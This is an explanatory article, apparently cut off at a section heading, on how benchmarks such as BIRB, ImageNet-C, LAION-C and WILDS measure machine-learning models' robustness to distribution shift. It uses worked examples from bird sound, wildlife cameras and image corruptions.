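# Benchmarks for out-of-distribution generalisation built from real-world data

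## Distribution shift and how a benchmark measures it

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to still perform well on data that differ from its training data. Any such difference is a distribution shift. Researchers use benchmarks to measure how much a shift harms performance. A benchmark is a fixed collection of data with agreed scoring rules, so that researchers can compare models.

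A classifier that names bird species from sound may be trained on focal recordings, which hobbyists make by aiming a microphone at one bird. An ecologist may then use it on soundscape recordings, in which an unattended microphone in a forest picks up every sound nearby. There, the bird may be far away and partly drowned out by other birds or rain. Most species in the training archive do not live in the forest, and one or two that do may be missing from the archive. *BIRB* (Hamer, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built around this situation, and every model tested did worse on soundscapes than on focal recordings.

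Machine learning theory usually assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, or "i.i.d.". Under that assumption, a developer can set aside some of the data, score the model on them, and expect about the same score in use. Amos Storkey points out in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) that textbook methods either take this match for granted or suppose that a mismatch makes no difference. He gives the example of a company that writes pattern-recognition software for its own cameras and then wants to sell it for other makes. The set-aside photographs all came from the company's own cameras, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well the software will work with other cameras.

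### The kinds of shift

The standard definitions need a little notation. Write x for an input (a sound clip, a photograph) and y for its label (the species). Then p(x) describes how often each kind of input turns up, and p(y) how common each label is. The conditional p(y|x) is the probability of a label once the input is known, and p(x|y) describes the range of inputs that a given label produces. The joint distribution factorises in two equivalent ways, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets side by side:

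p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Most of the named shifts are a change in one factor while its partner stays put.

| | What differs | What stays fixed | Bird example | Camera example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (strict sense) | p(x) | p(y\|x) | More clips from rainy nights, but a given clip still points to the same species | More photographs taken at dusk, but a given photograph still points to the same animal |
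| Label shift | p(y) | p(x\|y) | A species common in the archive is rare in this forest | Deer dominate at one camera, foxes at the next |
| Class imbalance | p(y) is lopsided within one dataset | Nothing need change between training and test | Thousands of clips of a garden bird, ten of an endangered one | Thousands of photographs of deer, a handful of a wild cat |
| Novel class | p(y) is zero in training and above zero in the test | No fixed partner | A forest species with no labelled training clips | An animal in none of the training photographs |

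Storkey argues that strict covariate shift does not matter if the model has learned p(y|x) correctly, because the right answer for each input stays the same when p(x) changes. The shift can cause errors when the model is too simple to be right everywhere, like a straight line fitted to a curve. The line fits best where training examples are dense, and the shift can move test inputs to a part of the curve where the line fits poorly.

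Label shift changes the right answer. Suppose a certain chirp is four times as common among species A's calls as among species B's, and the two species are equally common in training. The best estimate is then an 80% chance of A. In a forest where A makes up a tenth of the calls, the probability of A falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%, so B is the better guess even though neither species' song has changed. If the new species frequencies are known, they can replace the old ones in the calculation. If not, someone has to estimate them from the unlabelled test data.

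Class imbalance often leads to a shift, though it is not one by itself. Developers sometimes discard examples of common classes so that rare ones make up more of the training data. Storkey counts this as a deliberate shift, since the model will be used on data that is still imbalanced. Novel classes are formally the extreme case of label shift, but reweighting cannot help a classifier that has no output for them.

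Researchers define "covariate shift" in different ways. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) found contradictory definitions in use. Several required p(y|x) to stay fixed, but another required it to change. The review chose the fixed version, and *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) still defines the term that way. In bird-sound research, Hamer and colleagues use the term for a vast range of differences in the data, including changes of sensor and surroundings, without requiring p(y|x) to stay fixed. It may well change, because distance and rain can remove the notes that distinguish two species' calls, so that a clip that once clearly indicated one species is now ambiguous.

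The forest microphone fits awkwardly into the strict scheme. Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only where the input causes the label, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. A bird's species causes its song, so a new microphone changes p(x|y), and the forest's different mix of species also changes p(y). They mention such double changes only for completeness, as rare in practice and too hard to solve, but these changes seem routine in fieldwork. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built from real-world datasets, describes wildlife cameras that differ in light, colour, angle, background and vegetation, and also in how often each animal walks past. Theorists have since looked for assumptions that cover both changes at once, such as "factorizable joint shift". *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) extends this assumption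 to regression as well as classification, and notes the criticism that covariate shift or label shift alone is too narrow for common tasks.

Storkey's category of "domain shift" probably best describes a change of microphone. Nobody observes the underlying signal x₀, such as the song as it left the bird. The recorder records x = f(x₀), where f changes with the device and its position.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) summarises another division that applies across all of these: diversity shift, where test inputs come from a region that training never covered, and correlation shift, where a coincidental link in the training data weakens or reverses. As an example of correlation shift, if every training clip of a bird species came from the same hissing recorder, a model may learn to identify the species by the hiss, and it will then fail on a clean recording of the same bird.

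### Ordinary training, pretraining and embeddings

The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. An optimisation program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the average error on the training examples as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, f(xᵢ) is the prediction for example i, and the loss is the penalty for that prediction when the correct answer is yᵢ. The formula ignores which microphone or forest a recording came from. Each example carries equal weight, so a species with ten clips among ten thousand has a thousandth of the total weight, and a model can do badly on it with little effect on the average. Many methods for distribution shift add a term to this average, such as a penalty when the model's internal features differ between hospitals, and ERM is the baseline against which they are judged.

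Pretraining means training a model once, usually on a large and broad dataset, and then reusing it for another task. The new task mostly reuses the embedding, the list of numbers that the network computes from an input before producing its answer. In a bird classifier, the last layer turns the embedding into one score per training species, so it can't identify any other species. But the network produces an embedding for any sound. If training has gone well, two clips of the same unfamiliar bird will have similar embeddings, and a program can match them without retraining the network. Hamer and colleagues use the activations that feed the classification layer as their embeddings.

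Pretraining also makes it less clear what counts as out of distribution. A forest recording may differ from the bird archive but resemble something in a broader pretraining set, so whether it is out of distribution depends on all the data used to train the embedding.

### What the designers of a benchmark have to settle

For its scores to mean much, a benchmark must specify the training data, the test data, what information about the test conditions developers may use, and how the score is calculated. Koh and colleagues model the training and test sets as mixtures of the same domains, such as individual cameras or hospitals, in different proportions. If the test domains are absent from training, the task is domain generalisation, as when a model learns from some cameras and is tested on others. They call it subpopulation shift when every test domain also appears in training but in a different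 proportion. In that case they usually score a model by its worst domain, because a good average can hide a group on which it fails.

The third decision, about access, separates three research problems that otherwise look alike.

- In **domain generalisation** the developer gets nothing from the test domains. The model has to be ready for the forest before anyone has recorded there.
- In **domain adaptation** the developer also has data from the new conditions, typically without labels. A month of forest audio is available, but nobody has marked which bird sings when, and the model may adjust to the sound of the place.
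- In **few-shot learning** the developer gets a few labelled examples of each new class, perhaps five clips of a species that was absent from training, and the model must recognise it from those.

Real projects mix the three, but most benchmarks have not. Hamer and colleagues observe that the common test protocols for domain generalisation and domain adaptation assume exactly the same classes in training and test. The early few-shot benchmarks instead split the classes of a single dataset between training and test, so the test classes were new but the recording conditions hardly changed. In the forest, both the conditions and the classes are new.

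Access rules also have to cover tuning. Developers try many settings and keep the best, and if they choose by test score, they are in effect training on the test set. Koh and colleagues therefore supply a separate validation set with its own distribution shift. For the wildlife cameras, they use one group of cameras for training, another for choosing settings, and a third for the final score.

The choice of score affects which failures a benchmark reveals. Plain accuracy gives more weight to common species. WILDS scores its camera-trap task with an average over species that counts rare animals as much as common ones, and BIRB uses a ranking score, which measures how reliably a model ranks true calls above other sounds.

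### The shifted score and the gap

A benchmark for distribution shift usually gives each model an in-distribution score, measured on data like its training data, and a shifted score, measured on data from the changed conditions. The gap is the first score minus the second.

The shifted score and the gap can favour different models. In an invented example, model A correctly identifies 90% of held-out focal clips and 60% of forest clips, while model B identifies 72% and 57%. An ecologist who wants the most accurate species list from this forest should choose A, because it scores higher on the forest clips. A researcher who wants the model that loses less accuracy under the shift will prefer B, which drops 15 points where A drops 30. A small gap alone does not make a model good, since random guessing has a gap of about zero. Koh and colleagues ask developers to report both the in-distribution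 and shifted scores, partly because the two often rise together across models. A new method that raises the forest score from 60% to 65% may simply be a better classifier everywhere, leaving the gap unchanged.

Another problem with the gap is that the forest clips may just be harder. Suppose someone trains a third model of the same design as A on a mixture that includes labelled recordings from this forest, and it scores 65% on the same forest test. Unfamiliarity then explains about 5 of A's 30 lost points, and most of the rest come from faint and overlapping song that this kind of model would misidentify anyway. If the third model had scored 85%, unfamiliarity would explain about 25 of the lost points, though the raw gap would still be 30.

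In the WILDS wheat task, a model learns to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and is tested on photographs of North American fields. Farmers grow wheat more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to pick out. If the North American fields were denser, even a model trained only on North American wheat would score lower there than the European-trained model scores in Europe. Comparing the European-trained model's scores in the two regions would then exaggerate the harm done by the shift.

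Even under pure covariate shift, test inputs can be harder to classify than training inputs. In a toy example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, each input is a single number. The label is nearly certain for inputs far from zero, but at zero both labels are equally likely. The training inputs cluster around −2 and 2 and the test inputs around −1 and 1, while the rule linking input to label stays the same. Their figures imply that even the best possible classifier, which has learned nothing wrong, would misclassify about 0.5% of the training inputs and about 6% of the test inputs.

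The cleanest way to measure the drop in performance caused by a shift is to hold the test set fixed and change only the training data. Ideally, Koh and colleagues would train one model on the usual data and another on an equally large set from the test conditions, then score both on the same test examples. None of their ten datasets had enough labelled data from the test conditions to do this. Where they could, they trained the comparison model on a mixture of both kinds of data. This needs less new data but may understate the gap, because the comparison model has to fit two sets of conditions at once. For the other datasets, they compared the model's test score with its score on held-out data from the training conditions. They justify this for the wildlife cameras on the grounds that many cameras were split at random between training and test, so neither group should be harder than the other.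 That reasoning would not apply to the bird recordings, where every training clip is focal and every test clip comes from an unattended microphone.

One can also take the gap apart after the fact. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a standard two-part split. Let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the familiar and the shifted data, and let Z₀ and Z₁ be the model's expected loss on a given input under the old and the new p(y|x). Then

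E₁[loss] − E₀[loss] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

The first part is the increase in error caused by a different mix of inputs, with the link between input and label unchanged. The second is the increase caused by a change in that link. In the toy example, the whole rise from 0.5% to 6% falls in the first part, so that part can't be used to distinguish a harder test set from an unfamiliar one. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the two by using three terms: inputs that are harder but were frequent in training, a changed link between input and label, and inputs that were rare or absent in training. Extra recordings from the forest should mostly help with the last of these, and would help less with a clip in which rain has drowned out the bird.

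## Image benchmarks that vary one factor at a time, and what they can miss

Making the shifted test set from the familiar one avoids some of the problems of comparing two different sets. For example, a model can be tested on the same photograph with and without artificial fog. If it fails only on the foggy copy, the fog is the cause, because nothing else differs. Fog can also make an object harder for anyone to recognise, so a drop in accuracy may reflect added difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. Most controlled benchmarks follow this approach, some more strictly than others, and most use images.

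### How designers build a controlled benchmark

The best-known example is ImageNet-C. It starts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took ImageNet's validation photographs and applied 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity:

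- noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse)
- blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom)
- weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness)
- digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression)

Most of these corruptions imitate something that happens to real photographs. Gaussian noise appears in low light, for instance, and motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly. The program generates a different fog pattern for every photograph because real fog varies. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage developers from training on the corruptions, since they want to know how a model performs on corruptions it has not been trained on.

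They score a model on each corruption type c by dividing its errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ A(s, c)

Here E(s, c) is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, A(s, c) is AlexNet's, and the sums run over the five severities. Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts hard and mild corruptions on a comparable scale. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over all 15 corruption types. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

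ResNet-50, a much deeper network, has an mCE of 76.7%. Its error rate on clean photographs is 23.9%, about 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. Its corruption error is 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted-glass blur. ResNet-50 therefore keeps nearly all of its advantage over AlexNet when brightness changes, but loses most of it under glass blur. The main strength of a controlled benchmark is that developers can see which changes reduce a model's accuracy most and start work there.

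Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative version of the score, which first subtracts each model's error on clean photographs. By this measure ResNet was slightly less robust than AlexNet, so its better results on corrupted photographs came from being better at classifying photographs in general.

Handwritten digits allow even tighter control. A rotated-digit test trains the model on digits turned by certain angles and tests it on digits turned by others. A coloured-digit test links colour to the label during training and breaks or reverses the link for testing, so a model that has learned colour instead of shape fails. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) applies the same idea to photographs by adding a coloured square to every training image. The square's colour ranges from useless, with red and blue equally common in both classes, to a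 perfect predictor of the class. Separately, the paper holds back subclasses, so that a model trained on orchids, poppies and roses as examples of flowers must then recognise sunflowers and tulips.

A program can also draw the images from scratch, so the designer knows every factor exactly. dSprites, for example, consists of simple shapes that vary in colour and other properties. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses data like these to create three kinds of shift. If the task is to name the shape, *spurious correlation* could mean that most hearts in the training data are red and most ellipses are blue. Under *low-data drift*, the training data would contain only a handful of red shapes, and under *unseen data shift* they would contain none. In each case the test set has every combination of shape and colour equally often.

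Benchmark designers have less control over what varies when they use sketches and other renditions. *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Denton and colleagues, 2023) describes two such sets. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 images, found by searching Google Images for "sketch of" each ImageNet class. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images from 200 classes, found with search terms such as "cartoon" and "graffiti". The intended difference from ImageNet photographs is style, but a sketch and a photograph of a dog show different dogs, whose poses and backgrounds may also differ.

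Few-shot tests that hold out classes of a single dataset vary the classes instead of the appearance. Later versions take the new classes from other datasets, so the conditions change too. Hamer and colleagues criticise these later versions for leaving out class imbalance and for assuming that the new classes never occur in the training data. But a rare bird, for example, may well sing in the background of a training recording without being labelled.

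### BIRB's argument, and a method that fails on two shifts at once

Hamer and colleagues built BIRB because they doubted that progress on such tests would reach the field. Their argument comes down to three claims:

- Researchers who work on one factor at a time develop methods that handle that factor, and these methods may not combine into something that works on real data.
- The designer chooses the type and degree of difficulty, such as which classes to hold out and how many labelled examples to give, and it is unclear whether these choices resemble any real situation.
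- Steady gains on artificial datasets may therefore give a false sense of overall progress.

BIRB contains only sound, so its results can't show whether the claims hold for images. Hendrycks and Dietterich had expected the opposite, writing that progress on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains", because its corruptions are diverse and numerous.

ImageNet-C's summary score does depend on its designers' choices. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the world, but their mean corruption error (mCE) weights all 15 corruption types equally. A wildlife camera may face fog every morning but never frosted glass, so its owner would need a different weighting.

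Artificial tests are often harder than natural ones, so a test that is unlike deployment is not necessarily too easy. ImageNetV2 is a natural test, made of new photographs that researchers collected by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set. The general trend in Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, implies that a model as accurate as the best ones would lose about 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. By contrast, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, adjusted the most severe level of their edited images until either people or a standard model could do no better than guess.

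ImageNet-C may also be too hard because it gives a model no chance to learn about a corruption, even when the model meets the same one repeatedly. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a paper which argues that the benchmark therefore underestimates robustness in many applications. For example, a fixed camera on a foggy hillside takes thousands of foggy pictures in a row, and a model could use them to adjust.

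One simple adjustment is to shift the model's features on the new images so that their average matches the training average. TENT, an adaptation method that Boudiaf and colleagues test, includes a step of this kind inside the network. A small example shows that this can work well when one factor changes but badly when two do.

Suppose a classifier relies on a single feature. In training, that feature has a mean of 0 for class A and 10 for class B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The classes are equally common, so the overall mean is 5, and the classifier labels anything above 5 as B. It makes almost no mistakes. Now suppose a new camera adds 4 to every input. The mean of class B moves to 14, which is harmless, but the mean of class A moves to 4, only one standard deviation below the threshold, and the classifier mislabels about 16% of class A as B.

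Realignment subtracts the difference between the test mean and 5 from every input. Its effect depends on the mix of classes in the test data:

| Mix of A and B in the test data | Test mean | Change to every input | New mean of class A | Share of A misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 9.0 | −4.0 | 0.0 | almost none |
| 90/10 | 5.0 | none | 4.0 | about 16% |
| 99/1 | 4.1 | +0.9 | 4.9 | about 46% |

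If class A makes up a share π of the test data, the test mean is 4π + 14(1 − π), or 14 − 10π. Realignment subtracts 9 − 10π, which leaves class A at 10π − 5, so it returns to 0 only when π = 0.5.

The method fails because a new camera and a change in the proportions of A and B can both shift the mean, and the method corrects for both in the same way. At 90/10, the new camera raises the mean by 4 and the shortage of B lowers it by 4, so realignment does nothing. At 99/1, realignment pushes A towards the threshold and nearly triples the error.

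ImageNet-C would not reveal this, because it corrupts the same photographs and leaves the class mix unchanged. A developer who tested realignment there would see only the result in the top row of the table. The bottom row is closer to a forest where one species does nearly all the singing. The problem also occurs with real data. On bird recordings, Boudiaf and colleagues found that some established adaptation methods did worse than no adaptation.

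Controlled tests are still useful in this example, because a second one, with a 90/10 mix and the old camera, would also have exposed the flaw. The test mean there is 1, so realignment adds 4 to every input and raises the error in class A from almost zero to 16%. A benchmark that only combined the new camera with the 90/10 mix would show that realignment makes no difference, but not that two effects of equal size had cancelled out. An ecologist can use the combined test to check whether the method works in the forest, while the method's developer can use the two controlled tests to find what to repair.

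### Whether robustness to edited images carries over to new photographs

The BIRB paper's concern about misleading progress would matter much less if gains on edited images came with gains on natural shifts. Taori and colleagues tested whether they do, using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. They call a shift synthetic if someone modified existing images to create it, and natural if the images are unmodified.

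They first had to deal with the fact that better classifiers tend to do better on everything. Across 78 models with ordinary training, accuracy on the standard ImageNet test predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. So they fitted a curve β to those models, where β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model with standard accuracy x, and defined *effective robustness* as whatever a model achieves beyond that:

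ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. As an invented example, if ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically reach 68% on the shifted test, a model with the same standard accuracy that reaches 70% has an effective robustness of 2 points. A second measure, relative robustness, is the change in shifted accuracy from adding a technique to a given model. It helps identify techniques that raise effective robustness but make the model worse on both tests.

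Models' effective robustness to image corruptions only weakly predicted their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation across models was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes calculated to fool a model, the correlation was −0.05. Many techniques had made models clearly better on edited images but no better on new photographs. The drop on ImageNetV2 is unlikely to be due to harder photographs, because people classify them about as well as those in the original ImageNet test set.

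Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it did not help much. One of the best results came from a model trained with 300 million extra images, which lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. Another model trained on the same 300 million images showed no improvement. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because when Taori and colleagues trained on smaller random portions of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same.

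The pessimistic result has exceptions, which depend on the natural shift. On ImageNet-R, the set of cartoons and other renditions, combining two techniques that train on artificially altered images gave 11.2 points of effective robustness. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks were also unusually consistent across neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video test. But their relative robustness on that test averaged −8.5 points, which means ordinary models would have done better on it.

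The correlation of 0.24 is also for an average over many corruptions. Some individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than others, though training on those two did not produce natural robustness. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) presents a method for selecting corruptions, and reports selections that predict natural robustness better than existing corruption benchmarks do. This is a reasonable defence of synthetic tests, but it also implies that the usual selections were poor proxies, and researchers still need natural data to check whether a new selection is better.

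Benchmarks made of unedited photographs can also mislead, however. ImageNet-A contains only natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that once a model is more accurate than ResNet-50, each further percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Progress on ImageNet-A looks large mainly because the benchmark consists of one particular model's mistakes. Hamer and colleagues attribute the same problem to artificial datasets, but here it results from how real photographs were selected.

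Taori and colleagues ask developers to test supposedly robust models on natural shifts as well as synthetic ones. They explicitly do not want their results used as a reason to stop work on synthetic tests. Adversarial attacks are a security problem whether or not they resemble anything in nature.

### The defence of controlled factors

Wiles and colleagues defend controlled factors on the grounds that complicated shifts are made of simple ones. Take two attributes, a label y and a nuisance attribute a, such as the hospital that supplied an image. The frequency of a label is then

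p(y) = Σₐ p(y|a) p(a)

Low-data drift and unseen data shift change p(a), and spurious correlation changes p(y|a). Together, they can describe any shift in a and y. The framework assumes that the process that turns attributes into images stays the same. A new microphone need not violate this assumption if the designer lists "microphone" as an attribute and treats the new one as an unseen value.

This seems right as a description of shifts. But it doesn't imply that a method which copes with each simple shift will also cope with their combination, and Hamer and colleagues doubt that it will.

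The experiments in the same paper give support to both sides. Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models, using 19 methods on four datasets of simple objects and two real ones: tissue slides from several hospitals and wildlife-camera photographs. In many cases, pretraining and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) clearly beat ordinary training, a more hopeful result than that of the earlier DomainBed study. But no method was best throughout:

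- A network that learns to generate altered training images did best under spurious correlation, and pretraining did best under low-data drift.
- Under unseen data shift, pretraining won on the simple objects but not on the tissue slides or the wildlife photographs.
- Random changes of colour during training were essential on two sets of simple objects and harmful on the tissue slides.

A developer who chose a method by its results on rendered shapes would have chosen wrongly for either real dataset under unseen data shift. Results also depended on small design decisions. Methods differed on unseen colours when shape was the label and colour the nuisance, but every method generalised perfectly when Wiles and colleagues swapped the two. Using only the second version would have made the problem look solved.

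Controlled data can also reveal failures that would be hard to find any other way. Wiles and colleagues cite Schott and colleagues (2021), *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, as one of several studies that asked whether learned representations can interpolate between known properties, extrapolate beyond them, or combine them in new ways. With complex combinations of properties and several datasets, the representations did not do so reliably. Testing this requires knowing which properties each image has and which combinations the training data left out.

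In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether methods break down when shifts combine. They used datasets with several labelled attributes, such as portraits with labels for hair colour and smiling, and imposed one, two or three of the shifts from Wiles and colleagues at once, each on a different attribute. They compared 26 methods and trained over 100,000 models.

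Combined shifts were harder on average, but the effects of the individual shifts did not simply add up. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, harder than the other two combined, and adding either of them to it made the task almost no harder. Jeon and colleagues relied mainly on two datasets for this comparison because the others had too few images. A method that helped with one shift also tended to help with the others, even if its inventors had designed it for only one.

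This appears to be evidence against the claim that methods can handle one factor but not a combination of factors, though two features of the design limit its strength. First, none of the 26 methods could use data from the test conditions, so the comparison included nothing like realignment. Second, every attribute value, including each class, is equally common in the test sets of the controlled datasets, so they lack the uneven class mix that makes realignment fail.

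The methods also offered little benefit to combine. With pretraining, a plain ResNet-18 averaged 81.5% on the controlled datasets, while the four families of methods designed for distribution shift averaged between 77.8% and 81.0%. Simple augmentation averaged 83.7%.

Jeon and colleagues also ran the methods on three real datasets and concluded that the results agree with those on the controlled data. Their averages suggest that the agreement depends on pretraining. With pretrained networks, augmentation beat the plain ResNet-18 by about 2 points on the controlled data and nearly 7 on the real data. With networks trained from scratch, it gained about 7 points on the controlled data but lost nearly 3 on the real data, a loss not much larger than the reported uncertainty.

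*OOD-Chameleon* (2024) falls between artificial and natural data. It resamples real datasets with labelled attributes to set the amount of spurious correlation, label shift and covariate shift separately or in combination. The images remain real, and a developer can still tell which shift lowered performance. However, the method covers only labelled attributes, and it also assumes a balanced test set. The class mix shifts because the training data are imbalanced, which is the reverse of the situation in the forest.

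### Models that have already seen the corruptions

Interpreting any of these tests requires knowing what the model saw in training. That was easy when developers trained on ImageNet alone. Many image models now learn from enormous collections of web images, such as LAION, and the web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed photographs. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar images, so a high score on ImageNet-C may mean only that the model has seen such corruptions before. They cite earlier work that reached the same conclusion about benchmarks based on image style. The sketches in such benchmarks come from web searches, so models trained on web images may well have seen similar ones.

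Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that they expect to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. The rest cover it with stickers or geometric shapes, shift its segments and colours like a digital glitch, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. Each has five levels of intensity. Li and colleagues grouped ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as "dog" and "chair", to make a comparison with people practical. The set contains more than 130,000 images.

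Two results suggest that LAION-C's images are less familiar to models than ImageNet-C's, and not just more difficult. Models score lower on LAION-C than on a matching 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but this is weak evidence because Li and colleagues chose the distortions partly for being challenging. Better evidence comes from a standard measure of distance between two image collections, calculated from a network's features. LAION-C is about 70 units from LAION by this measure, and ImageNet-C is about 40 units from it.

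LAION-C separates models that score similarly on older tests. Across nine models pretrained on LAION data, scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on other common benchmarks. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or outperformed the best participants. In earlier comparisons, people had usually done better than models.

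LAION-C responds to the complaint that ImageNet-C has become too easy, but its distortions are less like what a model would meet in deployment. One of them turns an image into a mosaic of other pictures, which no camera does. Li and colleagues present the distortions as a stand-in for unforeseen challenges, which is a fair aim. But Taori and colleagues found that even robustness to corruptions that imitate real weather and camera faults had little connection with natural robustness, so a good LAION-C score should not by itself reassure someone about to install wildlife cameras.

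Jeon and colleagues also tested models trained on web-scale data, without training them on the task. These models averaged 82% on the controlled datasets and 32% on the real ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored about 93% on dSprites, 52% on wildlife photographs and 25% on satellite images. The contrast is a reason not to judge such models by simple shapes, but realism can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o also scored about 50% on a two-way clothing task in one of the controlled datasets. Rewording the prompt changed the dSprites score of another model, LLaVA-1.5, by 37 points.

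*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on ordinary objects that they have probably learned poorly, either because the object is incidental to the scene or because it appears in an unusual form. It doesn't look for categories absent from a model's training data, because those data are mostly secret and nobody can check. To find suitable examples, Lin, Bai and colleagues run several models that score how well a description fits an image. An example counts as hard if all the models rate the object's label as a poor match, and as simple if only some do. People then check the selection. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them hard, and all ten vision-language models in the study did notably worse on it than on ordinary examples.

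OODBench returns to everyday objects instead of mosaics and glitches, and Lin and colleagues report negligible overlap with the training data of models whose data are public. But they selected examples on which existing models did badly, much as ImageNet-A did. A small cup at the edge of a kitchen photograph can be hard to spot however many cups a model has seen. A low score on OODBench therefore reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty, and later models could improve on it quickly, as they did on ImageNet-A, without handling images from a new camera any better.

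## Benchmarks from cameras, satellites and hospitals, and the strength of ordinary training

WILDS tests models on images from cameras that are absent from the training data. Ecologists had already installed these cameras, so Koh and colleagues did not have to create a distribution shift artificially. Ecologists, hospitals and satellite operators routinely note which camera, hospital or year a record comes from, and these notes are enough to separate the training data from test data whose cameras, hospitals or years the model has not seen.

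### How WILDS turns existing records into a test

The procedure is much the same for most of the ten datasets:

1. Pick a grouping that the records already contain, such as camera, hospital, country or year.
2. Assign whole groups to training, validation or test, so that no test camera supplies any training photographs.
3. Train a standard network with ERM and choose its settings on the validation groups.
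4. Score it on the test groups, and compare the result with a familiar score.

Keeping groups whole makes this a test of shift. If the photographs were shuffled at random instead, nearly every test photograph would come from a camera that also supplied training photographs, so a good score would be weak evidence of performance on photographs from new cameras.

Koh and colleagues accepted a dataset only if it met three conditions. The shift had to make ordinary models perform much worse. The split and the score had to match a real use, which they decided on with experts in each field. The training data had to come from several groups, with each example's group recorded, because a developer who has slides from only one hospital can't tell which features of the slides are peculiar to that hospital.

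Because of the first condition, Koh and colleagues left out shifts they had examined that did little harm to performance, including several in Amazon and Yelp reviews. WILDS therefore contains only shifts that lower performance, and its average gap would be a poor estimate of the drop from a typical shift.

Koh and colleagues rejected another dataset, which recorded police stops in New York, because its large differences between groups did not seem to come from distribution shift. The task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Models did worse for some racial groups and locations than for others, as they would under a harmful distribution shift. But training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help, so Koh and colleagues attributed the differences to noisier data, possibly a product of biased policing.

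### iWildCam: new cameras

The wildlife dataset, iWildCam, has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. Each photograph's label is one of 182 animal species. More than 200 of the cameras supply the training photographs.

A fixed camera photographs the same trees and rocks every time, so a network can use the background as a shortcut for identifying animals. Suppose nine in ten animals photographed at a waterhole are zebras. A network can reduce its training error by linking the waterhole to zebras, without learning much about stripes. The shortcut also works on held-out photographs from the same camera, so it raises in-distribution accuracy. The background and the mix of species both change at a new camera in woodland, where there is no waterhole and zebras may be rare.

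The score is macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each species. F1 combines recall (the share of a species' photographs that the network identifies) with precision (the share of the network's identifications of that species that are right). An ERM-trained network scored 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from the test cameras, about a third lower. Koh and colleagues chose the network's settings for performance on cameras outside the training set, so the score on the training cameras is slightly lower than it could be and the gap is slightly too small.

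A change in the mix of species can lower F1 by itself. Imagine a network that recognises 80% of foxes and mistakes 5% of other animals for foxes:

| | Foxes identified | Other animals called foxes | Precision | F1 for foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 foxes in 1,000 photographs | 400 | 25 | 94% | 0.86 |
| 50 foxes in 1,000 photographs | 40 | about 48 | 46% | 0.58 |

The network classifies each animal exactly as before, but F1 drops by nearly a third because foxes have become rarer. The 16-point loss on iWildCam probably comes partly from this effect and partly from difficulty with unfamiliar scenes, but the two scores alone don't show how much comes from each.

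### Camelyon17 and FMoW: a new hospital and later years

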